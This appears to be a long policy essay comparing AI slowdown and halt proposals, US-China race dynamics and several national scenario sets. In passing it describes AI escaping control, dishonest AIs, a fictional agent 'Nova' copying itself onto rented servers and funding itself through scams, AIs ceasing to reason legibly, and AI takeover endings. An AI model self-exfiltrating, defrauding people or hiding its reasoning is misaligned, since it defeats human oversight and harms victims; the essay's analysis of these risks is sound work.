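A limit on training runs would gradually weaken if researchers kept finding ways to get the same results with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

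Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, equal to roughly two years of progress. Another such discovery could undermine the agreement with little warning.

They would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the checks. They think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Developers could keep making specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

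This is almost the opposite of Plan A, under which companies must publish their discoveries. A ban would probably protect the inspections for longer, but regulators would often struggle to apply it. A more efficient way to train a medical model, for example, might work just as well for a general one. Scher and colleagues say that they are "not excited" about restricting research and that it is normally a bad idea.

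### Enforcement and the way out

Inspections can expose a secret project, but they can't stop a government that breaks the rules openly or never accepted them. The coalition would use export controls to deny such governments chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of them pursued superintelligence anyway, coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Those means could include the kind of sabotage Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. Sabotage would have wider support if most of the world had signed the agreement, but the agreement wouldn't make it any less dangerous to attack a nuclear power that had refused to sign.

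Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting the halt open to debate. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a record of several years of solving the problems they set out to solve, and that experts should agree on which methods work. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a single, cautious project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power and relations between states.

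The first of these conditions could be hard to meet. Researchers can't show that a method works on very advanced AI if nobody is allowed to build it, and success with weaker models might not persuade people who expect superintelligence to behave differently. One advocate of a shutdown argued that later decision-makers should choose the exit themselves because they will know more. A defender of Plan A answered that the MIRI agreement would slow practical safety research in the meantime, and so has no good exit. Leaving the choice until later is reasonable, but the governments that sign would have little idea how long they are committing themselves for.

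### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would have drawbacks. People would go without whatever benefits better AI might have brought, and AI companies and their investors would lose money. Inspections might leak secrets. The United States would lose its technological lead, since American companies could no longer use their chips and researchers to train better models.

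The agreement would also give governments powers that they could abuse. It would concentrate AI infrastructure in monitored facilities and require officials to track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the race is more dangerous to freedom, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence built by a private company. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control by several countries.

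This answer depends on superintelligence being achievable fairly soon. If it is, some surveillance of researchers may be worth accepting to avoid rule by a handful of executives. But if AI progress would have stalled anyway, the public would have accepted the surveillance without gaining anything from it.

### Plan S

Zvi explains that the *AI 2040* team is sympathetic to Plan S, its own version of a full halt, but thinks it would be unstable and hard to win support for. Eli Lifland, a co-author of Plan A, ranks Plan S below Plan A but well above the plans that involve racing China. His favorite version of Plan S would stop AI development for at least three to five years, then proceed to expert-level AI and superintelligence much more slowly than Plan A does.

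MIRI's researchers also want people to build superintelligence eventually, if they can do it safely. They disagree with Lifland mainly about how capable AI should become while the world waits.

Lifland fears that the world won't be able to wait long. He personally estimates a 35 to 40 per cent chance that an international deal will dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, with dissolution accounting for about half of this. If the risk stayed the same in every five-year period, a deal would have about a 26 to 32 per cent chance of lasting 30 years without dissolving, and only a 5 to 8 per cent chance of also avoiding serious impairment. These figures are only a rough guide, since the risk might fall as governments got used to the inspections, or rise as chips improved. But they show why a pause of decades looks so unattractive to someone who shares his estimate.

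Lifland would therefore use the time to build better AIs, as long as humans could control them. If Plan A collapsed after three years, those AIs would already have done a lot of alignment research and perhaps helped governments make better decisions. Three years of Plan S would give the world time but much less research. He also guesses, though he isn't confident, that Plan S is more likely to collapse, because better AIs could help develop technology that keeps a deal working.

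Scher and colleagues doubt the AIs would be much help. Early AGIs might not be clever enough to solve alignment for superintelligence, and AIs that were clever enough might be too dangerous to build. Developers would also have to know their AIs were honest, or get useful work out of dishonest ones. Scher and colleagues call such a plan "an irresponsible gamble", though they accept that it might succeed.

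Plan S would also be simpler to run. Regulators could refuse every large training run, whereas under Plan A they would have to judge each year whether the next increase in capability was safe. Lifland accepts that Plan A carries a greater risk of catastrophe from misjudging this and scaling too fast. A clear rule against training new models might be easier to defend politically than a ceiling that rises every year.

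### Collapse or a failed alignment effort

The choice between the plans depends on two risks. A pause might collapse into a renewed race, and controlled scaling under Plan A might produce an AI that escapes control before anyone has solved alignment. Suppose, for simplicity, that a pause ends in disaster only if it collapses and the race that follows goes wrong. The pause is then safer than Plan A if the chance of collapse, multiplied by the chance that the resulting race ends in disaster, is less than the chance that Plan A ends in disaster.

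| | Danger of a renewed race | Danger of Plan A | A pause is safer if its chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's supporters | 50% | 15% | 30% |
| A pessimist about alignment | 95% | 60% | 63% |

The 15 per cent is Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance that Plan A would end in catastrophe, and the other danger figures are invented. Someone with the views in the top row should choose Plan A unless a pause would be unusually durable. The pessimist should choose a pause even if it would probably fail, because Plan A would be dangerous even if the deal held. People who agree about how fragile treaties are can therefore still recommend different plans.

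This calculation leaves out the danger of waiting. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that AI might help prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters. The longer people spend on alignment, the smaller the danger from AI becomes, while these other dangers add up. At some point further delay does more harm than good, and Alexander thinks that point is decades away, not centuries. Lifland thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A if deals almost never broke down, but he would still want superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years.

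Leaders could also lose patience before alignment is solved. Davidson warns in Forethought's critique of Plan A that presidents change and popular support for a pause may fade. A halt of several decades would have to survive many elections in the United States and at least one change of leadership in China. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders who suspected a secret project was close to success would face a particularly hard choice between trusting the inspections and ending the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves.

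In a comment that Zvi quotes, Nate Soares of MIRI says Plan A might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot". But switching would require governments to stop just as their AIs were becoming most profitable, and Soares expects people to push ahead instead.

### Fewer chips and a slower collapse

The danger of a collapse depends partly on how many chips are available at the time. The MIRI agreement avoids Plan A's deliberate hundredfold expansions of compute, but it leaves existing chips in place and lets factories make more under supervision. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that abandoned the agreement might build superintelligence before others could intervene. If governments had decommissioned the chips and the factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

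An essay on the forum LessWrong, *systematically dismantle the ai compute supply chain*, recommends such a halt. It goes further than Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres, because under its plan governments would get rid of AI chips and close much of the industry that makes them. The essay presents this as feasible because the main parts of the industry are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany. But China has its own chip factories, so the United States and its allies would have little reason to close theirs unless inspectors could confirm that China was doing the same.

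Smaller stocks of chips could slow an intelligence explosion. *AI 2040* uses a rule of thumb that ten times as much compute makes one about five times as fast. If the rule also works in reverse, an explosion that would take a year with the compute of 2030 would take about five years with a tenth as much, and 25 years with a hundredth. Nobody knows whether the rule holds over such a range, but even five years would give other governments time to notice and respond.

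Fewer chips would also make hidden ones more valuable. A member of the *AI 2040* team thought dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would be tiny compared with the world's licensed data centres under Plan A, but might be the most powerful AI project anywhere if the world had scrapped its AI chips. By 2040, its researchers might also have made their algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient.

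Scher and colleagues left the chips in place to make the agreement easier to accept and to let people keep using today's AI. Governments could take a middle course by limiting production and not replacing chips as they wore out. This seems safer than scrapping all the chips at once, because inspectors could finish looking for hidden chips before the legal stock became small. Less would also be lost if the fears about superintelligence turned out to be wrong.

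### The Manchester Compact

No government had agreed to anything like this by early December 2026. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. It advises against relying on the two leaders to slow AI down, but also against ruling it out.

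Shlomit Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) argues that the two countries could make a workable pact without trust if they agreed on warning signs and had enforceable brakes. The reasoning behind the MIRI agreement is similar, though its halt would begin at once rather than after a warning sign.

The most prominent official proposal came from Britain. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. As the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out, Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

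- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham proposed no halt and no limit on training. The compact includes a form of verification, but the experts would check companies. Neither Washington nor Beijing could learn from their work whether the other was training a secret model, so it couldn't support verified restraint between rivals. Burnham also didn't say what should happen if the experts found that a developer wasn't managing the risks.

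Success under the compact is closer to legitimate oversight. Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI, and that "elected governments serving the public" must shape its future. Taken literally, the principle of human control would rule out Plan A's handover, in which an AI has the final say over nuclear weapons. The principle about elected governments is awkward for an agreement that needs China's support. But a company that kept humans in charge throughout could apparently build superintelligence without breaking either principle.

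Even this more modest agreement faces obstacles. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China to join. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), an article on the Greek news site Enikos that draws on Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Without the United States and China, such a coalition could agree on safety standards but couldn't halt AI development.

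Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Kokotajlo now recommends the opposite order for the United States.

The compact could still be a step towards a halt. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust between governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Governments that learned to test models together might later find it easier to inspect data centres together.

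The MIRI agreement restricts training but mostly leaves existing models in use, on the assumption that they can't automate AI research or cause a catastrophe. If Burnham is right about how close AI is to improving itself, that assumption may soon be false. Governments would then have to control how people used existing models as well as how companies trained new ones, which Scher and colleagues warn would require much more invasive checks.

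## Do slowdown endings still assume a US win?

Scott Alexander introduced Plan A on Astral Codex Ten the week after America's 250th birthday. His post opened with a section called "A Is For America", which asked what it would take for the country's handling of AI to rank with D-Day among its finest hours. Given this framing, a reader in Beijing might suspect that the slowdown was a less confrontational way for the United States to win.

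Whether slowdown endings still assume a US win depends on what winning means. In the strongest sense, the United States rules the resulting world. In a weaker sense, the rival government falls, which could happen without the United States taking charge. In a still weaker sense, the good ending only needs an American lead at some stage, even a temporary one. In the weakest sense, American leaders make the choices that decide the ending.

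| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Plan A | MIRI agreement of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States rules the outcome | Yes | No | No |
| The rival government falls | Yes | No | No |
| An American lead makes the good ending possible | Yes | Partly | No |
| American leaders' choices decide it | Yes | Mostly | Shared with China |

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is an American win. The United States controls the world government, and a coup has removed China's rulers. The American advantage in chips lets OpenBrain recover after slowing down and lets the President reject the mutual slowdown that China wants. The turning points are an American committee's vote and the President's decision, while China's leaders mostly react. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate their bargain without humans, but it divides space according to the power that those American choices built up.

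The MIRI agreement isn't an American win in any of these senses. The United States and China would lead the coalition together, both governments would stay in office, and the United States would give up its technological lead. The halt doesn't depend on that lead, either. Scher and colleagues mention that Chinese companies are about six months behind only to show that America can't safely stop alone. If Chinese companies were six months ahead, the same argument would show that China couldn't safely stop alone. Either country's leaders could prevent such an agreement by refusing to sign.

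Plan A is harder to classify, because its terms and the story of how governments come to accept them point in different directions.

### A tie that starts with a lead

Under Plan A's shared ceiling, neither the US nor China wins, and the Chinese government is still in power in 2040. The AI Futures Project also rejects the usual moral case for winning. It guesses that the heads of the leading AI companies keep going partly because they see themselves as a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival chief executive. It agrees that people should generally choose the lesser evil, but it won't advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or global dictatorship.

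The United States still has more compute than China in 2040, and the Consortium favours members with more bargaining power. Other democracies might often side with Washington too, though *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that they probably wouldn't have much say, because China would object to any arrangement in which they could outvote it. These advantages could make the United States the most influential member of the Consortium, but it wouldn't control the outcome, because China can shut down US data centres.

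The American lead matters most at the beginning, when China has to decide whether to sign. According to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the team expects Beijing to share some of Washington's worries that AI is moving too fast, that it is disrupting society, and that an existential risk can't be ruled out. China also has reason to sign because it is losing. In a passage of *AI 2040* that the critic quotes, the United States is well ahead in capabilities in 2029 and has a large advantage in compute that will widen the gap.

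The table entry is therefore "partly". None of the deal's terms requires an American lead, and China has other reasons to want the deal. But the fact that China is behind is a large part of the story's explanation for why Beijing accepts foreign inspectors.

### Does China think it is losing?

The critic accepts that American models were perhaps eight months ahead in mid-2026, and that the United States also led in commercial jets and in the tonnage it puts into orbit. But *Is it Actually a Deal?* has a much longer list of things in which China leads:

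- **Energy:** batteries, solar panels, transformers, power plants and electricity.
- **Manufacturing:** electric cars, industrial and humanoid robots, computer-controlled machine tools, and small and mid-range drones.
- **Materials and components:** rare earths, most other metals, and older types of computer chip.

A government looking at this list might conclude that it was winning. For China to want the deal because it was losing, it would have to expect the gap in models to persist or grow. It would also have to believe that progress would be fast enough for a gap of months to bring American dominance across the board, and recognise this before it was too late. The critic is unsure about each of these steps. China, a rising and confident power, would have to change its view of itself within a few years, then accept one of the most invasive agreements in history.

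The critic also suspects that the team assumes Chinese leaders will come to share its view of AI, and thinks *AI 2027* made the same mistake. In that scenario, China's leader commits fully to the AGI race in mid-2026, starts nationalising AI research, and sets up a secure development zone at the world's largest nuclear power station. CNAS's August 2026 findings were mixed and much less dramatic.

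In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo conceded that if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, this would significantly undermine the team's account of why China would want a deal. But he argued, and the critic accepted, that it would also make it more plausible that the United States would want one, since the side that is falling behind generally has more reason to sign.

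The reply is a good defence of the deal, but it doesn't justify the story as written, which has to explain why the leading country would sign. In *AI 2040*, the United States leads, and it signs because the scenario assumes that it makes only good choices. China's government is assumed to behave as the team thinks it really would, so if China were ahead, the scenario would need a different reason for it to give up its lead.

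A close race could be worse for the deal than a clear lead by either side. Suppose the two countries' best models are three months apart. Washington expects its chips to decide the race, and Beijing expects its electricity and factories to. Each government thinks it will soon be ahead, so neither would sign to avoid losing. They would sign only if they feared the technology itself.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) agrees that Beijing's position in the race is the main difficulty. He argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Plan A meets his condition because it offers China a tie. But this threat works only if China depends on something the United States can restrict, so even an agreement that ends in equality would need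 American superiority to get started.

### The gap in late 2026

Newer estimates mostly put the gap below the critic's eight months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone could download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated in October that models of this kind were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so the size of the gap depends on the skill.

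Both estimates measure the race between the two countries imperfectly. They compare models the public can use, and companies may have better ones they haven't released. They also cover only models with downloadable weights, which may not be the best Chinese companies have built.

Beijing will decide based on how the gap looks from China, and someone who regularly read Chinese-language reports in mid-2026 would have had little reason to think China was losing. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a selection of such reports, includes one about a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that ranked first on some global benchmarks, and another that describes DeepSeek's V4 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks.

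The best counterargument is that an advantage in chips would matter more once AIs do the research. In *AI 2027*, talented Chinese researchers can make up for a shortage of compute as long as people do the research, and the scenario cites DeepSeek's V3 model as a real example. Once AIs do all the research in both countries, the country with more chips can run more of them, and its lead grows. The scenario forecasts that China will have about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and that the United States will have about 70 per cent in late 2027. If this reasoning is right, a gap of three months between today's models is a poor guide to the gap during an intelligence explosion.

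Anthropic, which published two scenarios for AI leadership in 2028, also thinks the gap could grow. It says Chinese AI trails so closely because of smuggled chips and "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. If the United States and its allies stopped both, Anthropic thinks they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead that large would make Plan A's account of China's motives more convincing, although Anthropic proposes it as a way to win. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these restrictions, because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones.

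The newer estimates therefore strengthen the objection. China was close enough in late 2026 to think it could catch up, and would conclude otherwise only if it trusted a forecast about automated research. Chinese leaders might come to believe such a forecast if American models began to pull away, but by then the American government would have less reason to offer a tie.

### A different race

China may also be trying to win on deployment rather than on model quality. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, deployment is its focus, and it offers cheap models that anyone can download and that are nearly as good as the best. It also makes devices and wireless networks, which could help it become the default supplier of AI infrastructure. By this standard, a country could be winning even if its models were a few months behind.

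Rhodium thinks China chose this strategy largely because American export controls left it short of chips. Beijing might therefore care more about having the best models than its present strategy suggests. But its leaders could come to prefer this strategy, particularly if it made other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

Some Western writers also describe the contest as fairly even. In October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a co-author of MAIM, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and China were building rival AI empires. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) carries a Chinese think tank's presentation of the essay. The two countries have nearly opposite strengths. America has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power and a strong manufacturing base but lacks the most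 advanced chips.

The essay also suggests that the race could weaken any country that takes part. A great power can seldom afford technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare all at once. In 2024, the American government spent more on interest than on defence (about $881 billion versus $874 billion). A Chinese official who found this convincing might prefer to wait for the United States to exhaust itself rather than sign a deal that would ease the pressure on both countries.

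The think tank recommended the essay to its readers but objected to the word "empire". It said applying the word to China reflected Western ideological bias, and that readers should treat it critically. Chinese analysts may well study American scenarios closely without accepting the role they give China.

In *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis*, the venture capitalist Bob Chen wrote a Chinese answer to a different Western story, about an economic upheaval caused by AI. He argued that China would be surprisingly well protected, partly because it was behind. Its companies had been slower to adopt AI, many of its people worked in manufacturing, and much of its business took place offline or through custom arrangements. Chen joked that there had been little for AI to replace in the first place.

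### Advice to Americans is not the same as an American victory

The AI Futures Project has obvious reasons to write for Washington. Rodriguez and Cox count Vice President Vance among the readers of *AI 2027*, and the team describes the four alternatives to Plan A as the main ways that the United States could respond to superintelligence. Planned Obsolescence calls Plan A both a recommendation for how the United States should handle superintelligence and an arms control deal. These descriptions are consistent, because advice written for one country can recommend that it accept equal terms with the other side.

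Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 also advise American policymakers, but in the better one democracies have a "commanding lead" in the quality, adoption and global spread of their models. Anthropic adds that a large lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. It would therefore use the lead to encourage cooperation, whereas Plan A gives up most of the lead in exchange for cooperation.

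Writing for one government does affect the plot, though. In its announcement, the team credits the delay of superintelligence to "decisive action" by both governments, but the writers give extra wisdom only to the American one. China is a necessary partner, but it seldom has a good idea that the Americans have missed. The American president proposes the deal, and in the dispute over AI that keeps learning after release, American regulators see the danger and Xi has to be persuaded.

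The rule was meant to make the plan harder to dismiss, since a deal that works with a self-interested China is more robust than one that needs China to be generous. But it makes American politics the least realistic part of the story. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that nobody can stress-test a policy by assuming the political transformation it depends on. He reports that individual members of the team gave Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, slightly lower than the range in the team's July interview. They also gave the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

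A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly complains that the plan seems to require American leaders to have accepted by 2028 that AI policy and China policy are the same subject, while most politicians treat them as separate. A president who saw AI as an issue of jobs and electricity bills might regulate companies at home without ever talking to China's government.

These criticisms concern whether American leaders would choose the plan, and they don't show that it is really a plan for a US win. The table entry is "mostly" because Beijing could still refuse, and then no US president, however wise, could carry out Plan A.

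### What Chinese readers saw

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) is the best evidence on how Chinese readers received these ideas. It examined 61 articles and discussions from mainland China about four Western works: *AI 2027*, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. *AI 2027* inspired more than 20 of them and probably reached over a million people. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mainly about deterrence between the US and China, inspired only six.

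About 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the work they described, and most treated it seriously. One user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

However, only 43 per cent of sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four works. The share was 60 per cent for *AI 2027*, but one popular technology account published a timeline of the scenario without any of the events involving China. According to AI Frontiers, the writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves, since the original works are freely available in China and some sources discussed the rivalry openly.

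Much of the slowdown ending is politically sensitive. One video guide on the Chinese site Bilibili covered that ending but skipped the protests that bring down the government. People who did discuss the politics were often annoyed. On Zhihu, several early commenters objected that *AI 2027* cast China as the antagonist, and some thought it was meant to influence American policy.

Chinese readers of the shortened versions learned that AI might escape human control, which gives both countries a reason to sign a deal. They didn't learn that their country was supposed to be losing a race, which would give China a further reason to sign. Officials can read the originals, and may have better information than either version contains.

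*AI 2040* came out two months after the survey, so these figures don't show what Chinese readers think of Plan A. They might like it better because China keeps its government and gets an equal ceiling, but they might also notice that the scenario portrays only one country as wise.

### What Chinese documents call a good outcome

The Chinese government's "A.I.+" plan, from August 2025, calls for AI to reach more than 70 per cent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*. The plan promises "a revolutionary leap in productive ability" and "higher-quality, beautiful lives". China could meet these targets for AI use without having the world's best model, or having it before the United States does.

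The public seems to share this optimism. Asterisk, a magazine, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI did more good than harm, compared with fewer than 45 per cent of Americans. But Asterisk warns that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a country that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s. The New York Times adds that officials may be silencing pessimists, and that censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes. The Chinese government would therefore face less public pressure than the American government to slow AI down, and if it chose to do so, it would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

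Chinese experts who talk to Americans describe a shared goal. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019. CISS wants the two countries to develop and govern AI together, so that it serves "the progress of human civilization" and the well-being of the international community. This is weak evidence about what Beijing would sign, because CISS doesn't set policy and a government that intended to race could use similar language.

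The adoption targets are more informative because officials have to meet them. They suggest that China could have a reason to accept limits even if it didn't think it was behind. If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories, schools and hospitals, a ceiling on the most advanced models would interfere with its plans less than with those of a country whose companies are trying to build superintelligence. But Plan A's cap on the number of robots would restrict an industry in which the critic thinks China leads, and Chinese negotiators would probably resist that more than the limits on training.

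Any agreement in the near future is likely to be much smaller. Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely, but that the two leaders might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), the two governments agreed later in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round planned for November, and to set up a communication channel. Agreeing to this did not require either government to admit that it was losing.

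## Futures that neither community portrays

Most of the endings described so far leave the United States, China or both in charge. The table sorts them by who holds power when the scenario ends and whether superintelligence exists by then. Asterisks mark the four scenarios from RAND's 2023 paper.

| Who holds power | No superintelligence | Superintelligence exists |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, alone or with allies | Coalition of democracies; the New '90s; US government takeover* | Aschenbrenner's settlement; US National Project; *AI 2027*, slowdown ending |
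| China | Authoritarian Advantage; Chinese surprise* | None |
| The United States and China, as partners or rivals | Cold War 2; the Corked Bottle; Mushroom Cloud Computing; MAIM; MIRI agreement; Plan S | Plan A |
| A wider group of countries | Global consortium* | None |
| A company or small group | American companies lead* | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, if the committee keeps control |
| AI systems | None | The AGI Coup; *AI 2027*, race ending |
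| Nobody | None | The Wild Frontier |

The MIRI agreement and Plan S contain no superintelligence while they last, though both might allow for it later. Some proposals, such as CNAS's and the Rideout strategy, don't appear because they leave the ending too open.

No scenario in this group has China leading in a world with superintelligence, or many countries sharing control of superintelligence. The only ending that puts a wider group of countries in charge is the consortium from 2023. The closest ending in RAND's later set is the coalition of democracies, which the United States leads.

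An empty cell means only that none of these works portrays such a future. Nearly all of them are in English, and Chinese writers may have portrayed some of the missing futures. The table also can't show who chose each future or how people in it treat AI systems, so some omissions don't appear as empty cells.

### Ten endings written for Europe

European policymakers have their own set of scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full stories behind the five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), each of which splits into two endings. The work isn't entirely independent of the safety forecasters', because CFG gathered informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

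| Scenario | Ending | Who holds power | Europe's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter | Nobody in particular | One European company nearly matches the leaders |
| Plateau | Decentralised Mayhem | Nobody, though security companies profit | The EU's cyber agency gains police powers |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy | A few American companies | 12 to 18 months behind |
| Big AI | Silicon Blackmail | Three American companies | Weakens its own rules under threat |
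| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia | Treaty countries and a few licensed companies | Signs the treaty and shares the revenue |
| Diplomacy | Unstable Pause | The United States and China | Its researchers can't study the newest models |
| Arms Race | Hot War | The United States and China, close to nuclear war | No role in the ending |
| Arms Race | Multipolar World | Three blocs | Monitors the truce and becomes the third bloc |
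| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution | Mostly AIs, which still consult people | No separate role |
| Take-off | Loss of Control | AIs | No separate role |

A Bright Winter describes a future absent from the first table, in which useful AI stops improving much and spreads widely. In 2027 the fictional leading company, FrontierAI, trains a model with five times the compute of any public model, but the result is only a little more reliable. AI stocks crash and start-ups fold. But the existing models are still useful, small versions run on phones, and freely available ones keep prices low. Slow progress gives people time to adapt, and doctors learn to cross-check what AI recommends. By 2029, people increasingly see AI as "just another tool in society's toolkit".

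The arms race also fades, without a treaty or inspections. American and Chinese officials conclude that AI won't give either side a decisive military edge, so they have less to fear from each other's progress. Supporters of verified restraint would welcome much of this, but nobody in the story chose it, and it happened because a training run fell short of its owners' expectations.

In Decentralised Mayhem, the same training run succeeds. Four months later, another American company releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and a research group soon removes its safeguards. Hackers cripple shops, logistics networks and local governments. Access to AI is about as wide as in A Bright Winter, but the models can do much more damage.

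In the Plateau story, progress levels off by late 2026. If it levelled off later, AI systems would probably be more capable, so giving everyone access to them might turn out more like Decentralised Mayhem.

Licensed Utopia would fill one of the empty cells in the first table. In it, an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly from scams and theft, before its developer shuts it down. The incident frightens governments into cooperating. Researchers later find a reliable way to detect deception in AI, and in 2031 the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty.

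Companies may then build AI up to a set capability level, and more advanced models need a licence. The treaty countries review the level every year and can raise it by a supermajority vote. Plan A's Consortium, by contrast, weights each member's opinion by its bargaining power. Licensed companies pay a 25 per cent tax, which the treaty countries divide according to population and development needs. Even in this scenario, the American president calls the safety breakthrough an American victory.

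The name is partly ironic, because a few licensed companies become very powerful, unemployment rises where workers have little protection, and a country outside the treaty tries to steal a model. In Unstable Pause, the alternative ending, AIs stop reasoning in language that people can read, and alignment research falls behind. The United States and China have agreed not to release more capable models, but by 2031 both are running them in secure government facilities, hoping for a scientific edge.

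Europe gains the most influence in Multipolar World. After a nuclear standoff over Taiwan, the United States and China agree to pause some military AI, and European and neutral auditors monitor the truce. Each new crisis gives the monitors more authority. The EU then argues that it can't inspect systems it doesn't understand, and gets permission to build advanced AI under joint American and Chinese supervision. But markets crash, and people live with the constant threat of war. An analyst who measured success by Europe's relative power would still rate this ending highly, so that measure has the same weakness as RAND's scoring.

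The two Big AI endings are better evidence of what Özcan and colleagues want Europe to avoid. In the Agent Economy, AI makes goods cheaper and does about 40 per cent of American cognitive work, but most of the gains go to people who own capital or have rare skills. In Silicon Blackmail, the EU tries to tighten its data rules, and the three dominant companies threaten to reduce their services or leave. European businesses can't manage without them, so the EU backs down.

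CFG warns that concentrated control of AI threatens the economic security and sovereignty of everyone who lacks it, "the EU in particular". Success for Europe therefore seems to mean being able to make its own rules without depending on suppliers who can punish it. Europe doesn't lead the world in any of the ten endings, even the more hopeful ones.

### What Canada might want

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop held in Ottawa in March 2025 by the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

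The scenarios combine three uncertainties about AI in 2030: how far it has advanced (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and how many developers are at the frontier (three). From the 30 combinations, the organisers picked five:

- **AI Stall:** AI is only slightly better than in 2026, but far more people use it.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is close to AGI, and one discovery could take it the rest of the way.
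- **Hypercompetition:** two or more superintelligences exist, and people control them.
- **Hyperpower:** one superintelligence exists, and people control it.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody controls the superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence, at least if it arrived soon. They still included scenarios with a controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on one.

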